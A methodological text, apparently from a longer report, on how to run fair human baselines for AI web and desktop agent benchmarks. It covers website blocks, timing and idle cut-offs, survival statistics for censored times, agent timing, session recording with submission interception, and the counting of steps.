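A page that opens normally for a person can fail for an agent. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) lists examples from the revision of OSWorld's tasks. Google Search and shopping sites blocked agents as robots, and the car rental site Budget.com began to show CAPTCHAs after the tasks were written. Other sites refused the agent's network address with a 403 ("access forbidden") error. NBA.com restricted access by region.

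Regional blocks are the easiest to fix, because researchers can run the agent from the same country as the people. For sites with strict defences, XLANG Lab added proxies, relay servers that give the agent a different network address. It assigned a single fixed address to tasks that required human verification. Where nothing else worked well enough, it replaced the site, for example using the ticket seller Ticketek instead of SeatGeek. Any human attempts on the old site then no longer match the task.

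Websites may also get the country wrong when an agent runs on a rented cloud machine. Hannák and colleagues rented 22 machines in Amazon's Virginia data centre, and nine of them received Google results with British links. The researchers suspected an error in a location database and stopped sending searches through Amazon. An agent on one of those nine machines could have failed a shopping task because it was searching British shops.

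Researchers can also make an agent look more like a person. Damião and colleagues used residential network addresses, pauses and natural typing, and encountered few CAPTCHAs, although some searches still failed. This is a doubtful solution for a benchmark, because many websites forbid automated access in their terms and the score would partly measure how good the disguise was. It is better to ask the site for permission, use a hosted copy, or accept the block and count it.

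Websites' defences against bots may also block the grader. The software that grades *Mind2Web 2* answers loads every page the answers cite, and a few sites blocked it. Staff then opened those pages by hand, passed any check for human visitors and saved the correct content. Without this step, the grader could have failed correct answers because it couldn't load the evidence.

If an agent succeeds on 12 of 30 tasks and is blocked on six others, its success rate is 40% on all the tasks and 50% on the 24 it could reach. The 40% is what a user can expect from the agent today, while the 50% is closer to a measure of its ability. Researchers who publish the higher figure should also report the human score on the same 24 tasks, because sites with strict defences may have harder tasks, and leaving those out could raise the human score too.

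### Screens, page code and terminals

People work from what they see on the screen, but many agents can also use commands and scripts. The research organisation Epoch AI examined all 361 tasks in a recent version of OSWorld to see how far an agent could get without the graphical interface. About 15% need only a terminal. In a further 30%, commands and short Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. One of these tasks is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a script can do in a few lines.

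These percentages reflect one author's judgement of what is possible on each task, checked by the other author on a random sample, and don't measure what agents did. Still, the difference seems to matter in practice. On OSWorld's leaderboard, agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher than those limited to the graphical interface, although they may have differed in other ways too. Some models without such tools downloaded software packages for handling files anyway, so withholding code tools may not be enough to make an agent work through the screen.

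The percentages for OSWorld's desktop tasks don't apply to web tasks, but agents can take shortcuts on the web too. An agent that reads a page's code can find a delivery charge far down the page without scrolling, and it can sometimes apply a filter by editing the URL. Many search agents also fetch several pages at once. People also have advantages, particularly with maps, photographs and menus that show their contents only when clicked.

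The results of *Mind2Web 2* suggest that neither browsing alone nor browsing with search and code tools is better for every task. OpenAI's Operator, which clicks through websites in a browser, fully completed 10% of the tasks. OpenAI's Deep Research, which can also use search and code tools, fully completed 28%. The two agents were also trained differently, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. Most agents did worse on tasks whose answers change over time, such as finding available hotels, than on other tasks. Operator and the human participants did about as well or better on them, which the paper links to their skill with live pages.

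### Equalise the differences or report them?

Researchers can equalise these conditions, for example by limiting the agent to screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. This makes the result easier to explain, because the agent can't do worse than people for lack of a view of the page, or better by using a script that reads 200 pages at once. It is also the natural way to test a claim that an agent can use websites as well as a person does, and it follows the rule of Burnell and colleagues that people and AI systems should work under the same conditions.

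The drawback is that the restricted score measures a setup hardly anyone would use, since customers who pay for an agent with code tools won't switch them off. Giving people the same tools is no better, because most people couldn't do much with a terminal. With commercial agents, researchers may not be able to choose the tools at all. *Mind2Web 2* ran every system but one through its developer's website, which left the researchers little control over the system's tools, browser or network.

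The alternative is to let people and agents use their normal tools, and to report which tools each used. This suits a firm deciding whether to hand work to an agent, because the firm cares about what gets done and at what cost. But the gap between people and agents then has several possible causes, and readers may attribute all of it to intelligence.

It is probably best to give people and agents the same task conditions and report the tools each of them uses. The task conditions include the site version, date, location, language, account and starting page, and there is seldom a good reason for these to differ. *ClawBench* shows that people and agents can even share a recording setup. Page code, terminals and parallel searches count as the agent's tools, just as eyesight and experience count as the person's. Blocks don't fit neatly into either group, so they need a separate count.

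A team with some budget left can also run the agent twice on the same subset of tasks, once with all its tools and once with only the screen. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the interface affects that agent's performance. Comparing the agent with people can't isolate this effect, because people and agents differ in many other ways.

### A setup procedure

The steps below are for a study on live websites in which people use their own computers. Hosted copies need fewer precautions.

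1. **Fix the settings.** Choose one browser and version, one language, one time zone and one city. Set a window size that fits the smallest screen in the study, such as 1280 by 720 pixels at 100% zoom, because many sites hide menus or filters in narrow windows. Use the same values for any agent whose browser the team controls.

2. **Build a template profile.** Create a new profile, don't sign in, and install only the extensions that the study needs. Turn off saved passwords, autofill and synchronisation. If the baseline excludes AI, turn off the browser's own AI features too. Completers who depend on an accessibility tool should keep it, with a note in the record.

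3. **Prepare the place for answers.** Create a blank document for each attempt and check that a completer can edit it from the template without logging in. If a task needs an account on some website, make a new test account for each attempt, or restore the old one to a written starting state.

4. **Check the location.** Run people and agents from the same city where possible, or at least the same country. Deny websites access to the device's GPS position, or set it to the same point for everyone. Then search for something local, such as "hospital", from each setup and see which city the results assume. This would have exposed the Amazon machines that got British results.

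5. **Measure the noise.** Run ten of the study's likely searches at the same moment in two identical clean profiles, and again in a profile set up like the agent's. If the agent's results differ from the others no more than the two clean profiles differ from each other, the setups are close enough. If they differ much more, look for the cause before anyone starts work.

6. **Test access on the day.** Open the main sites for each task from both the human and the agent setup, and note any CAPTCHA, error or regional restriction. If a task has become impossible for everyone, drop it for both sides. If only the agent is blocked, keep the task and record the block.

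7. **Run people and agents on the same day.** In the data of Hannák and colleagues, Google's results changed about as much from one day to the next as they did between US states. For prices and availability, aim for the same hour and save a screenshot of each relevant figure. *Mind2Web 2* has 57 tasks with answers that explicitly depend on the date or on changing information, and its researchers collected the agents' answers over about three months.

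8. **Reset after every attempt.** Export the logs first, then close the browser, delete the used profile and make a fresh copy of the template. Wait at least 11 minutes after the last search before starting the next task, as Kliman-Silver and colleagues did even though they also deleted all cookies. Export and upload will fill most of that time. Reset the agent's browser too, including any memory of earlier tasks that it keeps.

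9. **Write down what went wrong.** Somebody will sign in by mistake, use the wrong window or find that an extension has updated itself overnight. Record the deviation with the attempt, and decide whether to repeat it before looking at the grade.

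## Timing an attempt

The measured length of an attempt depends on when the clock starts, when it stops, and whether it keeps running while the completer is not working. Elapsed time is the time from the defined start of an attempt to its defined end. Active time is the part of elapsed time in which the logging tool counts the completer as working. Someone who starts at 10:00, spends 15 minutes on the phone and finishes at 10:40 has an elapsed time of 40 minutes and an active time of about 25.

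Elapsed time measures how long a user waits for an answer, while active time is closer to the labour an employer pays for. Recording both makes sense because nobody can work out one from the other afterwards.

### When the clock starts and stops

In *Mind2Web 2*, completers first read the task and make sure they understand it. They then delete all earlier data from Web Activity Time Tracker, the Chrome extension that logs their time, open a blank document and start the screen recording. From then on, planning counts as working time. They search, write the answer with its links, and export the extension's log as soon as they finish. After the export they may tidy the answer but must not look anything up, because the exported log would not include that time.

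The procedure doesn't time reading the task or tidying the answer, both of which an agent's time normally includes. Reading is usually a small part of a long task. The benchmark instructions in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) average 204 words, which take a little under a minute to read at 240 words a minute. Reading matters more on short tasks. The median first attempt in the study by Yin and colleagues took 75.7 seconds, and ten seconds of reading would be 13% of that.

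Tidying the answer could take longer than reading, especially if a completer has collected 20 links in rough notes and still has to put each one beside the right claim. For a comparison with agents, the clock should therefore stop at the last change to the answer.

People who read the task before the main timer starts can report prior knowledge or ask about an unfamiliar word without losing time. A separate reading timer keeps this advantage and lets researchers add the reading time back when they compare people with agents. Saving the time of each event is better than saving a single duration, because other researchers can then apply their own definitions of duration.

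| Event | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task shown | The instruction appears on the screen | A researcher or script submits the prompt |
| Work starts | The completer presses "start" | Same moment as above |
| Pause | The completer steps away, or staff fix a fault | The agent waits for somebody to reply |
| Answer final | The completer makes the last change | The complete answer appears |
| Reason for ending | Submitted, gave up, reached the cap or hit a fault | Submitted, gave up, reached a limit or crashed |

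### What the Mind2Web 2 timer counts

Web Activity Time Tracker adds up the time spent on each website and, according to its Chrome Web Store listing (2024), also tracks PDFs, images and other files opened in the browser. Time spent reading a report in a browser tab should therefore count, but time spent reading it in a separate PDF program probably would not. *Mind2Web 2* mostly avoids this problem by telling people to use only the browser during a task.

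The extension stops counting after a period without activity. Tooltivity's *Web Activity Time Tracker* review praises this because some competing tools keep counting every open tab at once. The review also mentions that a few users complained about inaccurate times, but the reviewer could not reproduce the problem.

The timer stops after a period of inactivity called the idle cut-off, which users can adjust. *Mind2Web 2* told the people completing its tasks to set it to 30 minutes. The instructions don't explain the choice, but a long cut-off makes the timer less likely to stop while someone is reading or thinking without touching the mouse.

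Suppose a completer works for 10 minutes, leaves for 20 minutes and then finishes in another 8. The elapsed time is 38 minutes. With a 30-minute idle cut-off, the timer never stops, so the active time is also 38 minutes. With a 5-minute cut-off, the timer stops 5 minutes into the break and records 23 minutes, of which 18 were work. If the tool also removes those 5 minutes, it records 18. It isn't clear from the store listing which of these the extension does.

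The computer's screensaver and lock settings may also affect the recorded time. According to Chrome for Developers' *chrome.idle* documentation, extensions can use this interface to detect when a machine has gone a set number of seconds without input, 60 by default. Chrome reports this as idle, but it reports a locked screen or an active screensaver as a separate state. If the tracker uses this interface and counts only active time, a screensaver that starts after 10 minutes would shorten a 30-minute cut-off to 10 minutes. The recorded time in the example above would then be 28 minutes, or 18 if the completer locked the screen before leaving.

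A short trial can settle these questions before the study begins. The tester sets the cut-off to 5 minutes, clears the log, browses for 2 minutes, leaves the computer alone for 10, browses for another 2 and exports the log. A total of 9 minutes means the tool counts the 5 idle minutes before the cut-off. A total of 4 means it removes them, and 14 means the cut-off isn't working. It is best to repeat the trial with the study's real cut-off, and to turn off screensavers and automatic locking on every computer.

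Anyone repeating the protocol today should also check the extension's version. Since version 2.3.0, the extension has included an optional widget that can display banners on participating websites, according to ChromeBoard's *Web Activity Time Tracker* page. Researchers should turn this widget off in the extension's options.

#### Choosing an idle cut-off

The right idle cut-off depends on how long people can work without touching the keyboard or mouse. Five minutes is probably enough for text, but video needs longer. Aji and colleagues tagged 39% of their questions as involving video, and someone watching a 20-minute recording to find one scene may not touch anything until it ends. *Mind2Web 2* excludes tasks that require understanding video, so a shorter cut-off would have lost less working time there.

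Some trackers treat sound as a sign of activity, which helps with video but can introduce other errors. In the forum thread *YouTube/media/etc. audible time not showing on barchart*, a user of ActivityWatch, another time tracker, gives the example of watching a video from 9:10 to 9:30 without any input. Most of the program's summaries included those 20 minutes, but its bar chart left them out. Researchers should therefore calculate times from the exported events and not copy them from a chart.

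The 30-minute inactivity cut-off in *Mind2Web 2* is longer than the average attempt, so it would rarely have stopped the timer. The published mean of 18.4 minutes is therefore close to elapsed time in the browser and could include breaks. But completers visited an average of 110 webpages per task, or about one every ten seconds, which leaves little room for long interruptions even if the count includes search results and repeat visits.

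If the tool can save the time of every click, scroll and keystroke, the team doesn't have to choose an idle-time cut-off in advance. They can calculate active time with cut-offs of 2, 5 and 30 minutes and see whether the result changes. A pause button also helps, because completers can distinguish reading from a break more reliably than software can.

### Platform timers and edit logs

Aji and colleagues used a platform that timed each question, and they report elapsed time. This method is simple and works even when people leave the browser, but it would give 38 minutes for the example above, and someone who went home without closing the question could add a whole night.

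Their results show how much a few long attempts can raise an average. Across all 30 attempts, the mean was 89.5 minutes but the median was only 54.6. The Thai attempts account for most of the difference, with a mean of 159.7 minutes and a median of 60.3. Those two figures imply that the five longest of the ten Thai attempts averaged more than four hours. Without the Thai attempts, the overall mean would be 54.4 minutes.

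Those long times could reflect hours of searching, or one or two timers left running while nobody worked. Elapsed time alone can't distinguish the two, but a log of page visits could, because a real four-hour search would leave hundreds of entries. Until somebody checks such a log, the median is the safer summary.

Gill and colleagues estimated task times from edit logs instead of using a timer. In their benchmark, KNOWS, agents research a topic and turn the results into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck in Google's office programs. While the benchmark was being built, annotators made a finished example for each original task, and Google Drive logged their edits at intervals of about three minutes. The researchers split each log into sessions at gaps of more than an hour and added up the lengths of the main annotator's sessions. They report a typical time of more than two hours per task.

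An edit log costs nothing extra and can be consulted long after the work is done, but it measures the work only indirectly:

- It misses any research that the person did before the first edit.
- It counts a 50-minute lunch as work, because only gaps of more than an hour end a session.
- It can include time spent changing the document while the team tested the grading script.

In the earlier example, a completer who made the first edit after 4 minutes and the last one at the end would be timed at about 34 minutes. An error of a few minutes hardly matters on a two-hour task, but it would make the method useless for two-minute tasks. The completers in KNOWS also built the benchmark, so newcomers might need longer. The estimates are still accurate enough for budgeting. Gill and colleagues assumed three hours per task at $15 an hour and calculated that attempting each of the 110 tasks once would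 cost $4,950. They decided not to run a controlled human baseline.

The same distinctions apply to the median of about 1.6 hours that Dong and colleagues cite for OSWorld 2.0. A published task time like this is hard to interpret without knowing whether it came from timing newcomers, from task writers timing themselves, or from the task writers' guesses.

### Time caps and people who give up

A time cap is the longest an attempt may last. It keeps a few impossible searches from using up the study's budget, but it also ends some attempts before the person has finished. The times for those attempts are censored, meaning that the full time is known only to be longer than the recorded time.

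Letting people give up after a set time is different from capping the attempt. In *Mind2Web 2*, people could stop after 30 minutes if they still had no clear path to a solution, and after an hour even if they had one. This is sensible for tedious tasks, because a person who has found the right list of 200 pages but has read only half of it after 30 minutes should continue, while someone who has no idea where to look may stop. Aji and colleagues let people give up after an hour, but at least five of the ten Thai attempts lasted longer than that.

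If people choose when to give up, the recorded time partly measures their patience. One person may stop at 31 minutes, while another who is equally lost continues until 60. A fixed time limit treats everyone alike and simplifies the statistics, but it can stop people moments before they finish.

#### How a short cap affects success

A cap can easily decide the success rate on tasks as long as the 302 search tasks in *VeriWeb* (VeriGUI Team, 2025). Annotators carried out each task and recorded the screen, their actions and the result of each stage. These demonstrations average 272.5 actions and 4.3 stages per task. One task is to list every film that earned over $1 billion, find the one with the highest return, and identify its highest award and the city where the film received it.

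Like other demonstrations, these recordings can't show how often people succeed, because the team kept only those that passed its checks, and annotators could adjust the stages before and during the work.

If new completers had 12 minutes for each task, they would need to perform an action every 2.6 seconds, without a mistake, to repeat an average demonstration in time. They would also have to work out the steps themselves, so they would probably complete almost nothing. A success rate of 0% would then reflect the time limit more than their ability, just as 100% would reflect how the demonstrations were selected. Neither figure would be a fair reference for an agent with no such time limit.

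A pilot is the best way to choose a time cap. If more than about a quarter of pilot attempts reach the cap, it is probably too short for measuring time, though it may still suit a study of what people can do in a fixed period. One hour seems adequate for the tasks in *Mind2Web 2*. It would have been too short for the questions in the study by Aji and colleagues, where half of all attempts lasted about 55 minutes or more.

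#### Why the 18.4-minute mean is too low

*Mind2Web 2* warns that its human times are underestimates, because people could give up and because they made mistakes or skipped steps. The mistakes may be the bigger problem. The researchers examined one human answer for each of the 30 tasks and found none with requested items missing, which suggests that few people gave up. But only 54% of attempts succeeded, so most of the failures were probably answers that looked complete but contained an error.

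Somebody who submits a wrong answer after 15 minutes might have needed 20 to get it right, with the extra time spent checking that a university is in the United States. The recorded time is therefore too short, much like a censored time, although the person believed that the work was finished. In *Beyond Task Completion*, programmers retried their failed tasks until they passed, which suggests one way to measure the missing time. The extra attempts would also have to be timed, and the people retrying would know that their first answer was wrong.

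*Mind2Web 2* says in its text that a task can take up to an hour, but its table gives a maximum of 44 minutes. The table probably averages the times of the three people who completed each task, which would hide the longest individual attempts.

### Averaging times when some people stop

Suppose five people attempt a task. Three succeed after 12, 18 and 25 minutes, and two give up after 31 and 60. The typical time could be anything from 17.5 to 35 minutes, depending on how the researchers treat the two who gave up.

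| Summary | Minutes | Assumption about the two who stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the successes | 18.3 | They would have taken about as long as the others |
| Geometric mean of the successes | 17.5 | The same, with less weight on long attempts |
| Mean of all five recorded times | 29.2 | They were about to finish when they stopped |
| Median of all five | 25 | They would have needed more than 25 minutes |
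| Mean time within the first hour, from a survival curve | 35.0 | The person who stopped at 31 had the same prospects as the one who carried on |

The assumption behind the first mean is clearly false here, since both people had worked longer than the slowest successful completer. The mean of all five is better, but it is still a lower limit. Only the median is certain from the data, because it stays at 25 however much longer the two people would have needed. This works as long as fewer than half of the attempts stop early and those that do have already passed the median.

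METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimates how long its tasks take people by using the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For three times, this is the cube root of their product. Excluding failed attempts makes some sense, because they may end early for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. But nearly half of the attempts at METR's longer tasks failed, and if slow people fail more often, excluding those attempts makes the tasks look shorter than they are.

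#### Survival methods

Survival methods come from medicine, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. The most common is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of people still working after each minute:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all finishing times up to t,

where d is the number of people who finish at a given time and n is the number still working just before it. In the example, all five are working until minute 12, when one finishes and the share falls to 4/5, or 80%. At minute 18, one of the remaining four finishes, so the share becomes 80% × 3/4 = 60%. At minute 25 it falls to 60% × 2/3 = 40%. Nobody else finishes, so it stays there until minute 60. The estimated median is the first time at which no more than half are still working, which is again 25 minutes. The area under the curve gives the mean of 35.0 minutes within the first hour.

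The Kaplan–Meier method becomes more useful when someone stops early. If the first person to give up had stopped at 15 minutes instead of 31, the ordinary median of the five recorded times would fall to 18 minutes, even though nobody finished the task any faster. The Kaplan–Meier median would stay at 25 minutes, because the method uses the person's first 15 minutes without treating the stop as a finish.

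A survival curve mainly assumes that people who stop have the same prospects of finishing as those still working at that moment. A fixed time cap meets this assumption well enough because it stops everyone at the same time. The rule in *Mind2Web 2* violates it by letting people stop when they can't see a way forward. A survival curve from data collected this way would probably still be too optimistic, though less so than a mean that excludes the people who stopped.

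The share of people who had answered correctly by certain times is a simpler summary, and it may be enough for a few dozen attempts. In the example, this share is 20% at 15 minutes, 60% at 30 minutes and still 60% at an hour. It requires no assumption about what would have happened after people stopped, and it counts a wrong answer as a failure rather than a quick finish. Readers can compare it directly with an agent's results at the same times. Time per successful task, which divides the time spent on all attempts by the number of successes, belongs with the comparison of people and agents.

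### Timing the agent

An agent's elapsed time can include waiting in a queue for the model, for a page to load, or for a person to approve something. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) attributes between 75% and 94% of the delay in the desktop agents it studied to model calls for planning and reflection. A faster internet connection would have saved those agents little time. An agent's time can also change when the developer updates the model or the servers running it become busy, even though the task stays the same.

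Aji and colleagues provide more recent figures, from 2026, for agents on the open web. They report the total time each system spent on all 423 questions, and the averages below are those totals divided by 423. Built-in search is the search tool supplied by the model's developer, Exa is an outside search service, and OWL is a system in which several agents share the work.

| Model | Search setup | Minutes per question | Correct |
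|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Built-in | 18.4 | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Exa | 3.2 | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | OWL | 17.7 | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Built-in | 6.4 | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Exa | 7.3 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Built-in | 2.8 | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Exa | 10.7 | 26.7% |

The same model could take almost six times as long with one search setup as with another, and the slower setup was not the same for every model. Reporting a speed for Gemini 3.7 Flash therefore makes little sense without naming the tools. More time didn't reliably bring more correct answers, as the results for OWL show. The times include grading, so they slightly overstate how long a user would wait. They also don't separate model calls from searches, so they can't show whether planning still causes most of the delay.

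#### Parallel work

An agent can run several searches at once. If it runs three 40-second searches in parallel, the user waits 40 seconds, but the computers do two minutes of work. The 40 seconds is the right figure to compare with a person's elapsed time, while the two minutes is closer to what the searches cost to run.

The same problem arises when researchers run many tasks at once. Gemini 3.7 Flash spent 129.5 hours with built-in search, summed over all questions, but the whole test could have finished much sooner. Dividing the test's elapsed time by the number of tasks would then make each attempt look far too quick. Researchers need a separate start and end time for every task. They should also use a few tasks to check that running many at once doesn't slow each one down.

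#### Waiting for a person

Some commercial agents stop to ask the user for help, as Gill and colleagues found with two AI browsers, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. The researchers gave no help, but they had to tell the agent to carry on alone. They decided that these two agents' clock times were not comparable with those of the others and reported monetary cost instead.

If an agent asks a question after 4 minutes and a researcher notices it 15 minutes later, the 15-minute delay comes from the researcher rather than the agent. To measure the agent alone, researchers should subtract such waits and report how often they happened. To measure what customers experience, they should keep the waits, ideally with a fixed reply time such as one minute. In either case, the time a person spends answering is human labour and should be recorded separately.

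#### Self-reported and hand-measured times

Many commercial agents display how long they worked, and *Mind2Web 2* used these times where they existed. Gemini Deep Research and Perplexity Deep Research did not display a time, so the researchers timed them by hand, and only on the 30 tasks that people also attempted. The published means for these two agents, 7.4 and 5.7 minutes, were therefore measured differently and on fewer tasks than the 8.4-minute mean for OpenAI Deep Research.

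A developer may start timing only when the model begins to work, which would leave out time in the queue, or may stop before the full answer appears. A researcher with a stopwatch may notice the end late, and a 30-second delay adds about 7% to a 7-minute run. Timing ten runs both ways would show whether the difference matters. For agents that run in a browser, a script can record when the prompt is submitted and when the answer stops changing.

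#### Failed runs

Agents have censored times too. OWL had a limit of 40 minutes per question and limits on the number of model calls and searches. Of its 423 attempts, 93 ended in a technical failure: 51 because one step took too long, 28 because the system had used up its model calls, four because it had reached the 40-minute limit, and ten because of various other faults. The average of 17.7 minutes includes all 93, although none of them shows how long a finished attempt would have taken.

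Other failures make an agent look fast when times are averaged over all runs. In *Mind2Web 2*, Hugging Face's open-source agent sometimes gave up after a formatting error without searching. ChatGPT Search took less than a minute on average, but fully completed only 6% of the tasks. Both the agent's log and the person's should therefore record why each run ended.

These differences affect the best-known comparison in *Mind2Web 2*, that OpenAI Deep Research took less than half as long as people. The two times come from different timing methods and different sets of tasks. The difference in timing methods probably can't explain the whole ten-minute gap, and the human time is more likely too low than too high. It therefore seems safe to conclude that the agent was faster per attempt in the spring of 2025, but the exact ratio is much less certain.

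## Recording the session

A session recording is the stored video, event log or network log of an attempt. Researchers need it to check how a completer reached an answer and to explain times that look odd. In *Mind2Web 2*, completers kept all their work on the recorded screen and submitted the video with the timing extension's log. These two records are enough to check most search tasks, but counting clicks from a video is slow, and neither record shows exactly what data a form sent to a website.

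### What each kind of record captures

| Record | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screen video | Everything visible, including pauses, pop-ups and half-written answers | Exact keys, hidden link addresses, other screens and phones |
| Visited-page log | Page addresses, usually with times | What the person read or did on each page |
| Clicks and keystrokes | Each action and its exact time | What the page looked like; reading without any input |
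| Page snapshots | Text and layout, often including parts below the visible area | Changes between two snapshots |
| Network traffic | The data that the browser sends and receives | What the person saw or meant to do |

Page snapshots often include the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and text on a screen that programs such as screen readers use. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that building the tree took between 3 and 26 seconds in desktop programs. A person can easily open another page in that time, so the snapshot could describe the wrong page. The tree may be quicker to build for web pages, but the time is worth measuring in the pilot.

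For search tasks, a video and a timestamped log of the pages visited are usually enough. Clicks and keystrokes are worth recording if the study will report steps or active time, as is network traffic if tasks end with an order, a booking or a message.

### Putting the records on one clock

Suppose the event log has a click on "Book" 760 seconds into an attempt, and the video shows the cancellation rules on screen at 761 seconds. If the log's clock and the video's clock differ by a couple of seconds, nobody can tell whether the person read the rules before or after booking.

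A monotonic clock is better for matching records than the computer's time of day, because it only counts forward, while the time of day can jump when the computer corrects it. *Work2Skill* (2026), which records people's computer work to build skills for agents, uses monotonic timestamps to match each action with its interface element. Where that fails, it takes the nearest action within 2.5 seconds. This margin seems reasonable for clicks, which people in *ClawBench* made about every six seconds, but at their typing speed it would cover roughly ten keystrokes.

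When separate programs make the video and the log, the simplest solution is a marker that appears in both. The completer clicks a button that turns the screen red at the start of the attempt, and again at the end. If the log puts these clicks at t₁ and t₂, and the red screens appear in the video at v₁ and v₂, then an event at log time t belongs at video time

v = v₁ + (t − t₁)(v₂ − v₁)/(t₂ − t₁).

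For example, the log might have the markers at 5.0 and 1,105.0 seconds, and the video at 5.4 and 1,106.9. The gap grows from 0.4 to 1.9 seconds, so a single correction at the start would not be enough. A click at 555.0 seconds in the log belongs at about 556.2 in the video.

Each action should be paired with the last screenshot taken before it. A screenshot taken just after a click may already show the next page, so the person would seem to have clicked on something that wasn't there.

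### The five layers of ClawBench

Zhang and colleagues record five layers of data for every run, human or agent.

| Layer | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the whole session | Yes | Yes |
| Screenshots of actions | Yes | Yes |
| Network traffic | Yes, a median of 777 requests | Yes, medians from 0 to 773 by model |
| Agent messages | None | Reasoning and calls to browser tools |
| Browser actions | Yes, with mouse movement | Yes, without mouse movement |

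Only the agent messages have no human equivalent. The number of tool calls is counted from these messages, so the human row of the results leaves it out. Asking people to think aloud would produce a record similar to the messages, but it would probably slow them down.

The other layers exist for both people and agents but can look very different. People left 191 to 271 milliseconds between keystrokes, and agents left 3 to 16. The video has 15 frames a second, or one every 67 milliseconds, so an agent can type several letters within one frame, and only the event log shows those letters separately.

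#### Blocking the final submission

To prevent real transactions, an annotator first completes each task and identifies the network request that would commit it, such as the one that places an order. The annotator records the request's address pattern, type and required data. During later runs, a browser extension and a monitoring program check outgoing traffic, save the contents of any matching request and block it before it reaches the website.

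The system blocked the chosen request in all 153 human runs and didn't block any ordinary navigation. It blocks only that last request, so an agent that has to register on Doodle before it can send a poll still creates a real account. The researchers left out tasks that involved several irreversible steps or real payments they couldn't safely intercept. They also checked 464 other requests containing words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment", and found that none did anything irreversible.

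A blocked request doesn't prove that the agent succeeded. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still typing the delivery address when its run ended. The shop's software had already sent a preliminary request with the address, city and phone number empty, which triggered the interceptor. A run can also pass without a blocked request. The published success rates imply that the automatic judge passed 215 of the 1,224 agent runs, but the interceptor fired in only 111, so at least 104 passes had no intercepted request. The grading rules allow some of these, such as a run that stops at a phone check after completing everything before it.

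Researchers who use this method for a human baseline need to warn participants that they won't see a confirmation. Otherwise, someone who clicks "Place order" may assume the click failed and try again. The clock should stop at the blocked request, and the participant should then see a message that the task is over.

#### Human runs as references for the judge

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the task, the human run, the agent's run and any blocked request, and judges whether the agent reached an equivalent result. The agent may take a different route from the person. The human run is particularly useful for showing what a finished form should contain, which is hard to write down in advance for 144 platforms.

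Zhang and colleagues compared the judge with a human reviewer on all 153 runs from each of two models. The verdicts matched on 93% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs and the reviewer passed 13. They disagreed on 23 runs, so they never passed the same one, and all 130 matching verdicts were failures. When few runs succeed, it is therefore important to report agreement on passes separately, even if every task has a human reference.

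### When recording changes the work

With some recording tools, people have to work at the tool's pace. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) collected 36,000 human sessions to help train a web agent. A Chrome extension recorded workers' actions and took screenshots but could miss some of them, so workers had to wait after each action until the page had loaded and the extension had taken its screenshot. If it didn't take one, they took one by hand. Training and an on-screen warning discouraged them from acting too quickly.

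This is sensible for training data, because a model can't learn much from a click without the matching picture. But the waiting makes the sessions unsuitable for measuring how long people take. Even two extra seconds per action would add 40 seconds to a session of 20 actions. Nobody can subtract the delay afterwards without knowing how long each person would have waited anyway.

The workers also had an unusual amount of guidance. Many tasks came as a list of steps, such as going to a pharmacy's website, searching for coffee, filtering by brand and opening the most relevant product. Workers ticked off each step and left a note if they couldn't complete one. A person who has to work out the steps alone would probably need more time and make more mistakes.

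*AndroTMem* (2026) changes the work even more by having annotators operate the phone indirectly. They look at a screenshot and label the next action as a tap, long press or swipe, and the software carries it out. The data also include a written reason and a summary for every step. The session's length therefore mostly measures annotation time.

A recorder that runs in the background is better for a baseline. *OpenCUA* (2025) describes one that saves video, mouse and keyboard input, and accessibility trees on people's own computers while they work. Even this could slow down an old laptop. The team can check in a pilot by using the full recorder for half the attempts at each task and recording only video for the other half. If the full recorder adds more than a few percent to the times, the team should drop the heaviest layer, probably the page snapshots.

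### What counts as a step

Step counts, which are popular because they seem easier to compare than times, depend on how someone decides to combine recorded events into steps. The raw log in *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026), for example, contains mouse movements, separate entries for pressing and releasing a button, drags and keystrokes.

Suppose a person clicks a search box, types "london", presses Enter, scrolls down three notches and clicks a result.

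| Counting rule | Steps |
|---|---|
| Every press, release and scroll notch, without mouse movements | 21 |
| Every click, key and scroll notch | 12 |
| Every action, with typing and scrolling counted once each | 5 |
| Every group of actions that needs only one look at the screen | 3 |

All four rules are defensible, but the largest count they produce is seven times the smallest. Including mouse movements would widen the difference. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) stores these movements but leaves them out of its action counts because they would inflate the totals. Zhang and colleagues found that adverts reloading on Doodle also added to the number of recorded actions, although neither the person nor the agent had done anything.

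#### Why 68 steps and under ten are hard to compare

Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) report in *OS-Omni* that people needed an average of 67.54 steps and 201 seconds per task. The benchmark covers computers, phones and the web, but these averages exclude the web tasks. The participants had basic software skills and had not seen the tasks before. For comparison, the paper gives 15.0 steps and 112 seconds for OSWorld.

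Abhyankar and colleagues report much lower numbers for OSWorld. Two graduate students wrote down the shortest sequence of actions they could find for each task, often starting from an answer in an online forum, then carried it out to check that it worked. The average was under ten actions for every application except the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, which averaged 13.6.

The sevenfold gap in step counts overstates how much longer OS-Omni's tasks are, because the two studies counted different things. OS-Omni's 67.54 steps come from people seeing a task for the first time, who presumably explored and corrected mistakes, while the OSWorld sequences contain no mistaken steps. Some of the difference is real, since OS-Omni's tasks often involve several records or applications. People took 1.8 times as long on them as the OSWorld figure, though this ratio is rough because it compares a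 mean with a median.

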